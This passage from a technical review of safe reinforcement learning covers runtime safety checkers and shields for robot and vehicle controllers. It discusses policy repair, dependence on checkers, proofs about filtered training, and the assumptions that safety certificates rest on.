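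Passing the stopping rule in step 2 is weak evidence of safety. Zhou and colleagues used 20 runs per round in one experiment and 10 in the other. If 20 independent runs pass without an override, the true share of runs that need one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For 10 runs, the figure is 26%.

It is therefore safer to leave the checker in place after the repair. Its slow optimisation will run much less often, because it starts only when the policy reaches an unsafe state in simulation.

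### What a perfect copy can cost

A policy that copies the checker also copies its driving style, which may be slow or clumsy. Zhou and colleagues derived a bound on the damage. They assume that each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1 and that the original policy is the best possible one for that cost. Let H be the number of steps, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that a run contains at least one, two and three overrides. The checker then raises the expected total cost by at most

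ε₁ × H + ε₂ × (H − 1) + ε₃ × H × (H − 1)/2.

The first term accounts for one override, which can spoil every step that follows it. The last term allows for another override at every step in between, each of which can spoil the rest of the run, giving the sum (H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 = H × (H − 1)/2.

For example, take a run of 100 steps with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.002. The three terms are 10, 4.95 and 9.9, so the overrides add at most 24.85 to the expected cost. Runs with three or more overrides are one-fiftieth as likely as runs with at least one, but they contribute almost as much to the bound. If their probability rose to 0.02, the bound would be 113.95, which is uninformative because it exceeds the highest cost a run can have.

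This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller. But the bound applies to the policy and checker together, and a network that reproduced their joint behaviour exactly would have the same loss.

### Staying close to the original policy

Suppose the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy brakes at 3 m/s², which is too weak. The checker might substitute full braking at 5 m/s², and naive repair would train the policy to do the same. Steady braking at 4 m/s² would also stop the vehicle in time and is closer to the policy's original choice of 3 m/s².

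Zhou and colleagues' second method looks for such compromises. It minimises the difference between the new policy and the original one, on the condition that the checker never has to intervene. The difficulty is that training changes the network's weights, while the safety condition is about the states the system passes through. They get around this by improving the recorded runs first and fitting the weights to them afterwards:

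1. Naive repair produces a policy without overrides and a set of safe runs.
2. An optimiser makes small changes to these runs. The actions move closer to those the original policy would choose, while every state stays safe and every step still obeys an approximation of the dynamics model.
3. The policy trains on the changed runs.
4. Naive repair removes any overrides that have reappeared. The procedure then returns to step 2, until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

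They tested both methods on Mountaincar, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Under the original policy, the car took 83.8 steps on average but was always exceeding a newly imposed speed limit when it reached the top. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimal-deviation repair raised it to only 84.9, a fifth of the increase.

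In the driving test, a network had learned from recordings of manual driving to keep a car at 8 m/s in the middle of its lane. The researchers tested it on a simulated roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. The car skidded out of its lane and stayed out, although the safety rule required it to return within five seconds. The checker used a simple approximate model of a car, without access to the simulator's dynamics.

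| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from the middle of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m |
| Original policy, with ice | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original policy and checker, with ice | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Naive repair, with ice | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Minimal-deviation repair, with ice | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

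Both repaired policies met the safety rule without the checker. The naive one had also learned from the checker to slow almost to a halt. When the researchers removed the ice, the naive policy still steered inwards at the same place and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, probably because it had learned to compensate for a skid there. The other policy stayed in the middle of the lane. However, the test used a single roundabout with the ice always in one place, so it doesn't show how either policy would handle ice elsewhere.

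### Learning from rewards while another controller drives

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, considered training a policy on a safe controller's actions a year before Zhou and colleagues, but decided against it because the policy might inherit that controller's poor performance. Instead, they used the overrides to decide when to train the policy, and had it learn from a reward.

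Phan and colleagues pair a neural policy with a *baseline controller*, a backup that provably keeps the system safe if it starts in any of a known set of states. When the policy proposes an action that would take the system out of this set, the baseline controller takes over. In the older Simplex design they built on, the baseline controller then kept control permanently. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy once the danger has passed, and they retrain the policy in the meantime.

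The retraining happens in "shadow mode". At every step, the program computes the action the policy would have taken, simulates it for one step without sending it to the motors, and gives it a reward. In a test with a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles, the policy earned 10,000 points for reaching it and lost 20,000 for an action that required a takeover. The policy also continued to train on samples from its original training, which made the changes more stable.

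The rover made 10,000 trips. The baseline controller took over in 456 of them, for about 71,000 steps in total, and each of those steps gave the policy one update. Phan and colleagues then ran the updated policy alone from 1,000 starting positions. For comparison, they also gave the original policy further ordinary training.

| Training | Trips with an action that required a takeover | Trips that reached the target |
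|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 100 | 865 |
| 71,000 updates in shadow mode | 8 | 970 |
| 71,000 more updates of ordinary training | 108 | 668 |
| 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 879 |

Shadow mode improved the policy more with 71,000 updates than ordinary training did with 3 million. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the states used for training. Ordinary training starts from random positions, while the baseline controller is in charge mostly near obstacles, where the policy has just made a mistake. Takeovers therefore concentrate training on the rare states in which the policy needs practice.

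In a second test, the policy controlled an insulin pump for a simulated patient with diabetes. The researchers had deliberately stopped its training early. The baseline controller could only switch off the pump, since no action can reverse an overdose. It did so in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The policy did not change during those later runs, so they are good evidence that it needs a takeover in fewer than about 0.03% of runs, at least for this simulated patient.

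It is less clear whether the policy has to practise its own actions. In a pendulum test with policies that learned from scratch, those trained only on substitute actions proposed unsafe actions in all 1,000 test runs, while those penalised for unsafe proposals did so in none. But Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) found in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* that retraining on the baseline controller's actions worked about as well as shadow mode. Their policy regulated the voltage of solar panels in a small local power network. The results may differ because their policy was already competent and its training data still included the unsafe proposal that had caused each takeover, along with its penalty. Training on the baseline controller's actions has the advantage of not requiring a simulation.

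Both teams kept the baseline controller. The retrained rover would still have needed it on 8 trips in 1,000. Damare and colleagues also searched for slightly altered sensor readings that would make their policy choose an unsafe action. They seldom found any, and when they did, the baseline controller took over and kept the system safe.

### Changing only the states that need it

Zhou and colleagues' ice test showed how training on a few bad states can change a policy's behaviour in good ones. Guan and Li avoid this by never changing the original network. Their *Recoverability Policy Editing* adds a second network, whose output δ(x) corrects the original policy's action π(x), and a gate g(x) that is either 0 or 1:

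edited action = π(x) + g(x) × δ(x).

When the gate is closed, the car follows the original policy exactly. Two *Bellman operators*, update rules similar to the safety Bellman equation, calculate the values that determine when the gate opens.

The first operator calculates F, which is 1 in the policy's feasible set and 0 elsewhere. In each safe state x, its update replaces F(x) with F(f(x, π(x))), the value of F in the state that the policy's action leads to. The second operator calculates the recoverability G, which is above zero in every recoverable state. In theory, the gate opens when F = 0 and G is above zero, and closes when F returns to 1.

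Freezing the original policy also keeps these calculations valid. F describes what that policy can handle, so it would go out of date if training changed the policy.

Real traffic has too many states to calculate either value exactly, so neural networks estimate both. The network for F learns from simulated drives. Every state before a failure is labelled 0, and every state in a drive that doesn't end in failure is labelled 1. The correction network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for bringing the car back into the feasible set. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds for F keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing.

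Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The edited policy drove safely in 117 of these 244 (48%). It also drove safely in 1,451 of the 1,464 scenes that the original policy had handled, but failed in the other 13. The number of unsafe scenes fell from 244 to 140 (127 + 13), a net reduction of 43%. The abstract reports a 48% reduction because it leaves out the 13 new failures.

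These new failures also show that the estimates are imperfect. With an exact F, the gate should almost never have opened in scenes that the original policy could handle alone. It opened in 85 of them, and these must include the 13 failures, because the car drives exactly as before when the gate stays closed.

If the same rates held elsewhere, editing would cause more failures than it prevented for any policy that fails in fewer than about 1.8% of scenes. The true break-even point could be lower, because the test set contained many hazardous scenes and the gate may open less often in ordinary traffic.

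Ordinary retraining did far worse. Guan and Li used reinforcement learning to change all the weights of the original policy, with the same training scenes. The retrained policy was safe in 45.5% of the 244 bad scenes, almost as many as with editing, but in only 871 of the 1,464 good ones. By these figures, the number of unsafe scenes roughly tripled, from 244 to 726. The original policy had failed in every training scene, which makes forgetting likely. Guan and Li mention several techniques that limit forgetting but didn't include any in this comparison.

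The edited policy still needs its gate, so the networks for F and G must run for as long as the car drives, acting as a learned checker inside the policy. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if the values of F and G are exact and every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The car uses estimates of these values, which the proof does not cover.

### Repairs with a proof

Removing the checker requires evidence about every run, not just a sample. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) obtains this evidence by building formal verification into the repair. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and use one fixed action in each.

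The verifier starts with all permitted starting states, grouped into boxes. For each box, it uses the dynamics model to compute a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach in the next step. If no region ever touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe. When a box does lead to an unsafe state, the repair begins:

1. The program looks for another action that is safe for the whole box.
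2. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there, which must now lead to one more safe step than before. It keeps going back until it succeeds or reaches the start.
3. A solver chooses one action for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, and prefers choices close to the original controller.
4. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

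If the vehicle coasts from 23.5 metres at 15 m/s, it reaches the wall in the 16th step. The program would detect the problem when the vehicle was 1 metre away and would have to go back 15 steps to find a state in which braking still helps. This search is the slow part, and a list of states from which a crash can no longer be avoided shortens it. In a similar cruise-control problem, repair took 163 seconds on average without such a list, 29 seconds when the program built one during the repair, and 3 seconds when it had the exact list from the start.

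In a larger version of this problem, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead. It changed about 8% of the controllers' behaviour when it had the exact list. Retraining the same controllers on the verifier's counterexamples also led to a proof, but changed 97% of their behaviour.

One result casts doubt on stopping rules like that of Zhou and colleagues. A controller that steered a simulated car between obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Sampling may have missed a rare collision, or the collision may have been impossible, because the verifier's regions include states the car can't reach.

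Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as safe is safe from all permitted starting states, either for a stated number of steps or forever. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though it may not find a repair. It will find one if a repair exists among the actions it searches, the verifier's regions are tight enough to confirm it, and the solver doesn't run out of time.

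Here the changes become a small addition to the controller's circuit, so the checker can be removed and nothing has to predict or judge actions during operation. However, the method applies only narrowly. The proof depends on the dynamics model and the starting states, the controller has to be of a special kind, and the tests involved systems with only a few variables. Kresse and colleagues regard larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

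A proof also lapses when the surroundings change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a policy that already has a proof of safety and add a new obstacle. The proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. It also satisfies

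B(next state) ≤ λ × B(present state),

where λ is between 0 and 1, so a value that starts at or below zero can never become positive.

The method repairs the certificate only inside a box around the obstacle, rather than starting again. It first keeps the policy unchanged and adjusts just the last layer of the network that represents the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the policy too, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

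Lv and colleagues added five obstacles to each of four small control problems, and local repair worked for all of them. Retraining the whole policy succeeded within two hours in only three cases. In those three, local repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast, an average of 17.3. After five repairs, the policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

Lv and colleagues also compared a single repair with a shield that overrides the policy at every encounter. In one of the problems, with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times over 200 runs and used 573 seconds of computing time, while the repairs took 96 seconds. At that rate, the shield has used more computing time than the repairs after about 33 runs. A shield would therefore suit an obstacle that soon disappears, while a repair would suit one that stays.

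The repaired policy needs no overrides around obstacles it already has a certificate for. But each new obstacle requires another repair, and the slowest reported repair took over 15 minutes. Until the repair is finished, a checker or a safe stop has to protect the system.

### When the checker only answers yes or no

Many robots have a collision checker that reports whether an arm position is allowed, but not the distance or direction to the nearest forbidden position. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy using only such yes-or-no answers.

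Their policy plans the arm's next 20 positions at once, starting with a rough guess and improving it in several small changes. A safeguard follows each proposed change from its starting point and uses the collision checker to test positions along the way. If one is forbidden, the safeguard narrows down where the boundary lies and cuts the change short just before it.

The same safeguard operates during training. Once it has cut a change short, making the proposal longer has no effect on the result, so the network has to learn to change direction instead, which requires information about how the boundary runs. The program gets this information by checking pairs of points on opposite sides of a position near the boundary. When only one point in a pair is allowed, the pair gives a rough indication of where the forbidden region lies, and averaging these indications gives the approximate direction.

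Ma and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where an arm had to move a bottle past an obstacle. They started with a pretrained robot model and 150 demonstrations.

| Policy | Successful runs out of 30 | Safe steps | Time to plan 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 13 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| Safeguard, without learning from the boundary | 8 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Safeguard, with learning from the boundary | 11 | 100% | 1.345 s |

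The gain in safety is clear, but with only 30 runs each, the differences in success could be due to chance. The simulator gave the collision checker exact information about the scene, which a real robot would have to get from its sensors. The safeguard can shorten a change but can't alter its direction, so it can't find a way around an obstacle by itself.

The safeguard stays on after training, and planning with it takes 19 times as long as with the unguarded policy. Ma and colleagues report no runs of the trained policy without the safeguard, so it is unknown how far the policy itself has learned to act safely.

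## Does training under a checker slow learning or make the policy depend on it?

A policy that trains under a checker never experiences the consequences of its dangerous actions, because the checker replaces them first. Suppose the vehicle is 23.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, with a filter that makes the smallest safe change. Whether the policy proposes coasting or braking at 1, 2 or 4 m/s², the filter brakes at about 4.2 m/s². All these proposals earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this loss of information *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The policy might propose coasting throughout its training and then hit the wall on its first drive without the filter.

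The policy won't necessarily come to depend on the filter. Hard braking lowers the vehicle's reward, so training may still teach the policy to slow down earlier and avoid the states where the filter intervenes.

### Switching the checker off after training

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to find out how often a policy comes to depend on its checker, which they call "run time assurance". The policies had to balance a pendulum or dock one simulated spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target, had to obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer, and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s.

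The researchers used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, while SAC also reuses older experience. They tried four checkers on the docking tasks. Two handed control to a backup controller at the last moment, and two made the smallest safe change to each action. One of each kind used a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to see whether the state was still safe.

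To measure dependence, Hamilton and colleagues ran every finished policy 100 times with the checker and 100 times without it. They called a policy dependent if its reward and success rate dropped sharply without the checker. The pendulum policies mostly did equally well either way. The table shows the results for the PPO policies in two-dimensional docking, with each row averaged over ten policies.

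| Checker during training | Penalty for overrides | Docked, checker on | Docked, checker off | Steps over the speed limit, checker off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, set defined in advance | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Backup controller, set defined in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Backup controller, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Backup controller, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
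| Smallest change, set defined in advance | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Smallest change, set defined in advance | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Smallest change, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Smallest change, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |

Policies depended most on the checker after training with smallest-change checkers and no penalty. These checkers altered the action in almost nine out of ten steps, so the policies in effect relied on them to brake.

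The first row shows that success rate alone may not reveal dependence on the checker. Without the checker, these policies docked almost as often but broke the speed limit in two thirds of their steps. The reward also contributed, because it did not include the speed limit in the rows without a penalty. Policies trained with neither a checker nor a penalty also broke the limit in about half of their steps.

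A penalty for overrides reduced dependence but eliminated it in only one of the four cases. The penalty may have been too small. Each override subtracted 0.001 from the reward, while docking added 1, so a policy that relied on 200 overrides per run lost only a fifth of the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues left testing a larger penalty to future work. In three dimensions, the same penalty prevented any real drop in success for three of the four checkers. With the fourth, the policies hardly ever docked.

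Chance also had a large effect on the results. The researchers retrained the policies that used no checker for each of the four comparisons, so those results should have been similar. But average success rates ranged from 20% to 47% for the policies trained without a penalty, and from 68% to 93% for those trained with a penalty for speeding. Differences of 25 points in the table may therefore mean little, but a fall from 96% to 19% is hard to explain by chance.

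Overall, the most reliable way to get a policy that worked without a checker was to train it without one and penalise its violations. That is acceptable in a simulator, but where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a checker and penalising the policy when the checker overrides it.

### Why a perfect filter costs no reward in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become, which researchers have also worried about. If a policy trained with such a filter comes within ε of the highest total reward achievable under that filter, then when it runs with the same filter, it is also within ε of the best policy that never violates the specification.

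The proof compares two equations. Let V(x) be the highest total reward that the system can expect from state x onwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. If the policy may choose only safe actions, then

V(x) = max over safe actions a of { r(x, a) + γ × E[V(x′)] },

where r is the reward for the step and x′ is the next state. If the policy may propose anything and the filter decides what happens, then

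V(x) = max over all actions a of { r(x, filter(a)) + γ × E[V(x′)] },

where x′ now follows from the filtered action. A perfect filter only ever puts out safe actions, and it can put out every one of them, because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. For example, the vehicle's policy at 23.5 metres can propose anything from 0 to 5 m/s², and the filter turns these proposals into exactly the safe range from about 4.2 to 5. Both maxima therefore run over the same actions, and the two equations are the same. Because γ is less than 1, they have only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same too. The second part of the proof is simpler. The policy earns the same reward during filtered training as it does in the real system with the filter, because the same actions reach the motors.

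Besides a start in the maximal feasible set, the theorem requires a perfect filter and bounded rewards. The dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time. The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm would find a near-optimal policy in an ordinary problem of this kind.

The barrier filter that makes the vehicle start braking at 37.5 metres is overcautious. It rules out some safe behaviour, so the best policy under it may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

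### Zero violations, and sometimes faster learning

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained five policies with each method.

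One filter, a form of model predictive shielding, accepted an action if a learned fallback policy could then safely bring the car almost to a stop within 100 simulated steps. Training with this filter produced no violations. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of the safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. One of those methods limited the expected cost of violations, and the other ended a run after each violation.

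Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the Circle task, the rollout filter also made learning much faster, because the reward encourages speed close to the wall and an unfiltered policy crashes in many of its attempts. The advantage was smaller in the Goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles. The theorem gives no guarantee about learning speed.

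The count of zero failures also covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. It excludes any failures during the fallback policy's training, which had already taken two million steps. However, one fallback policy can serve many task policies as long as the dynamics and the specification stay the same.

Other experiments suggest that a checker can speed up learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that could slip into lava. It earned a high reward early in training with a shield, whereas without one it eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In a second task, the agent never learned to evade an adversary unless it had a shield. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, a checker reduced the amount of experience PPO needed, especially when overrides carried a penalty. SAC often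 learned worse with a checker and no penalty, but that comparison is less informative because SAC rarely docked in any set-up.

### Optimal with the filter, dangerous without it

Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the docking results, because it assumes the filter stays in place after training. Two policies for the vehicle could differ only at 23.5 metres and 15 m/s, where one proposes coasting and the other proposes braking at 4.2 m/s². With the filter, both brake at 4.2 m/s² and earn the same reward, so if one is optimal, so is the other. Without the filter, the first crashes. A policy can therefore be optimal with the filter and still depend on it to avoid crashing.

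Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one also causes problems. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They extended the theorem to such games, showing that if both players use perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy, neither could gain by switching to any other safe policy.

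In simulation, policies that trained with a learned filter and kept it won 76.5% of their games. Four other methods trained policies without the filter. Adding it afterwards raised their rate of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed below 54%. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to the best of these methods lowered its win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and made it no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter constantly interrupts them.

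A similar problem affects robots that learn from demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can push such a robot away from the behaviour it was shown, and tries to prevent this by collecting more varied demonstrations. So it makes sense to include the filter in training if the system will operate with one. Otherwise, training has to discourage actions that trigger overrides.

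### Training a policy to manage without its checker

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed SAILR to keep the system safe during training and to produce a policy that is safe without the checker. SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe with high probability from the starting state, though the backup may be poor at the task.

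SAILR works as follows:

1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The checker compares the risk of this action with the risk of following the backup policy. If the proposal is too much worse, the backup policy takes over and brings the system to safety.
3. The training data record the override as the end of the run, with a reward of −1.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these data.

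If the vehicle's policy proposes coasting at 23.5 metres, the real vehicle brakes and stops safely. But in the training data, the run ends there with a penalty, and the policy loses all the reward it could have earned later. A policy that scores well on these data must therefore rarely trigger an override, so removing the checker should make little difference.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose training comes within ε of the highest total reward possible on the modified data. Let p be the probability that the best policy for the original task would trigger an override. The learned policy, running without the checker, then satisfies

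- loss of reward compared with the best policy ≤ 2p/(1 − γ) + ε
- risk of failure ≤ the backup policy's risk of failure + ε

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the highest possible total is 100. If the best policy would trigger an override in 1% of cases, the first term of the bound is 2, a small loss. At 50% the term is 100, which equals the highest possible total, so the bound rules nothing out. An overcautious checker therefore reduces reward here as well.

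The same ε appears in both bounds, but the second needs a much smaller ε to be useful. If a policy's total reward is within 0.5 of the best possible, out of a maximum of 100, the second bound still allows its risk of failure to exceed the backup policy's by 50 percentage points in the worst case. In simulated robot tasks, however, SAILR produced policies that ran safely without the checker, and it caused far fewer failures during training than the standard methods in the comparison.

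### Feedback about overrides

A simpler and less drastic form of feedback than ending the run is to record the action that the system carried out as if the policy had chosen it. With this feedback, Hamilton and colleagues' SAC policies balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps without the checker. PPO policies trained the same way lasted only 65 steps on average, and in two-dimensional docking they almost never succeeded, even with the checker on. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the constant overrides kept these policies from exploring. Another likely reason is that PPO's calculations assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, which is false after an override.

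A fixed penalty for each override is the most common form of feedback, but it is hard to set. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several values in a task where a robot had to press the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of overrides. At 0.1, the policy prioritized avoiding overrides over everything else, and its performance collapsed.

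A fixed penalty also preserves much of the action aliasing, because it penalizes an almost safe proposal as heavily as a reckless one. One remedy is to scale the penalty to the size of the correction, as Li and colleagues did for human takeovers. At 23.5 metres, the penalty for proposing to coast would then be 21 times the penalty for proposing to brake at 4 m/s², since the filter has to add 4.2 m/s² of braking to the first proposal and 0.2 m/s² to the second. The policy can then reduce its penalty by moving its proposals closer to safe ones. Markgraf and colleagues report that proportional penalties have often outperformed both fixed penalties and no penalty, including in an experiment with real quadrotors.

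They also analyse a design that treats the filter as the last layer of the policy's network. Training then calculates how a small change in the proposal would affect the executed action. For the coasting vehicle, the effect is zero because the filter brakes at 4.2 m/s² with or without that change. Aliasing therefore does more harm in this design than in one that treats the filter as part of the environment. With an added term that penalises unsafe proposals, this design can match or outperform the other.

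Thumm and colleagues reduced emergency stops without relying on a penalty. Their checker looks ahead over the whole duration of the proposed action. If an emergency stop might become necessary, the checker substitutes another action early, either a verified random one or one that moves the robot to a safe point near its intended position. In a simulated task where a robot arm worked close to a person, this cut emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. These figures leave out the early substitutions, so the policy may depend on the checker as much as before.

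More recently, *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared training under a checker with training under a penalty alone. The policy controlled a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a quadrotor, and also chose how long to wait before its next command. Longer waits save communication but leave less room for error. When the researchers retrained the policies without the checker's overrides and the penalty for them, the average wait became 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter. Both were removed at once, so this result doesn't show which one mattered. When they kept an adjustable penalty but removed the overrides, the waits were 21% to 52% shorter than with the full method, and the quadrotor violated the safety condition in up to 35% of cases.

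Haroon and colleagues had little success with PPO, but in the docking study PPO benefited more than SAC from a checker. The best algorithm therefore seems to depend on the task and the size of the penalties.

After training, their SAC policies needed no overrides in the standard tests, so removing the checker would have changed nothing in those runs. Unfamiliar conditions can bring the overrides back. One of their other policies, for the pole on a cart, needed an override in 0.04% of steps, but in 13.9% when the researchers made the system 30% lighter. Further training can also bring overrides back, as it did for the Pong policy that lost what it had learned about catastrophes once it stopped encountering them.

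## What can a checker certify, and what does it miss?

A checker with a model and a specification can supply a *certificate*, a proof about what will follow an action. Every such certificate is conditional:

If the dynamics model, disturbance limits, current state estimate and specification are all correct, the harm named in the specification will not occur within the stated horizon.

A checker can certify that an unsafe event will not occur within a set number of steps, or that it will never occur. A probabilistic checker instead certifies a maximum probability that the event will occur. When the vehicle is 23.5 metres from the wall and travelling at 15 m/s, the checker triggers full braking and certifies that the vehicle will stop 0.25 metres short of the wall. The table shows what happens when one condition fails.

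| Condition | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | The vehicle needs about 29 metres and hits the wall at more than 6 m/s |
| Limits on disturbances | The checker allows for no slope, but a downhill road takes 0.5 m/s² off the braking | The vehicle needs about 26 metres and hits the wall at more than 4 m/s |
| State estimate | The sensor reads a metre too far, so the vehicle is really at 22.5 metres | The vehicle hits the wall at 2.5 m/s |
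| Specification | A bicycle leans against the wall and sticks out by half a metre | The vehicle stops short of the wall, as certified, and hits the bicycle |
| Horizon | The checker looks only 20 steps ahead | The checker lets the vehicle coast, and it crashes at the 25th step |

A checker's output does not show when a condition its guarantee depends on has failed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 systems that judge robot behaviour, concludes that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the criteria, state estimates and assumed dynamics match the real task.

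### When the model comes from samples

Engineers seldom know the exact probability of each outcome, so they estimate it from trials. Suppose the robot on the six cells really slips in 10% of its moves to the right. There is a 35% chance that it never slips in ten trials. A shield built on ten trials without a slip would treat "right" in cell 2 as risk-free, although one such move in ten ends on the ice.

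Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with a range. For example, after one slip in ten trials, the 95% range for the probability of slipping is 0.3% to 44.5%. After 100 slips in 1,000 trials, it narrows to between 8.2% and 12.0%. The shield must keep the system safe even if the probabilities at every step are the worst the ranges allow.

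It does this with a risk budget:

1. For each state, a program calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible and the opponent does its worst.
2. The run starts with a budget p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation over the whole run.
3. At each step, the agent proposes an action and a new budget for every state that might follow. No state may get less than its limit from step 1, and a violation counts as a budget of 1. The shield permits the proposal if the average new budget, under the worst probabilities, is no higher than the current one.

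For example, suppose the budget is 10% and an action has a 6% worst-case risk of immediate failure. If the agent takes the action and survives, its remaining budget r must satisfy 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × r ≤ 0.10, so r is at most about 4.3%. That is too little for the agent to take the same risk again with probability 1. This shield therefore limits the total risk of a run, unlike the probabilistic shields described earlier.

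The shield guarantees, with 95% confidence, that any policy obeying it breaks the specification with a probability of at most p. This requires all the sampled ranges to be right at once, so each one needs a much higher confidence than 95%. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, each range would need 99.995% confidence, which makes the ranges wider.

The researchers tried this on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Their robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could build one. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were few. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, so the proof is better evidence than the tests. Because the robust shields are cautious, they reduced reward when samples were few, and in a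 slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide to build any shield.

No number of samples proves that an outcome never happens, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the list of possible outcomes is known or that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, the chance of missing a given possible outcome in 300 trials is less than 5%. But a tyre that bursts once in a million trips breaks that assumption, and the samples would not show it. The samples in these tests also came from a simulator. If a simulator has better brakes than the real vehicle, more samples only narrow the ranges around the wrong value.

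### When the checker can't see the state

Suppose the robot no longer slips but could be in either cell 2 or cell 3. "Left" is safe from cell 3 but leads onto the ice from cell 2, so a cautious checker has to block it. "Right" is safe from both cells and takes the robot to cell 3 or 4, where the checker can permit "left" again.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tracks every state consistent with the actions and observations so far, and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of those states is the true one. This is stricter than requiring a safe action in each state. Suppose a corridor has a pit at each end, and a robot can detect that it is next to a pit but not which one. Each of the two positions has a safe action, but neither action is safe in both.

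The method requires a model of which observations each state can produce and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model must include every real transition. It may also include transitions that never happen, though these make the method more cautious. If the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact.

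Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the list of possible states but no shield. These agents still made unsafe choices, and unshielded agents sometimes did so even after training. The list only summarises the past, so it doesn't show whether the next action could lead somewhere unsafe.

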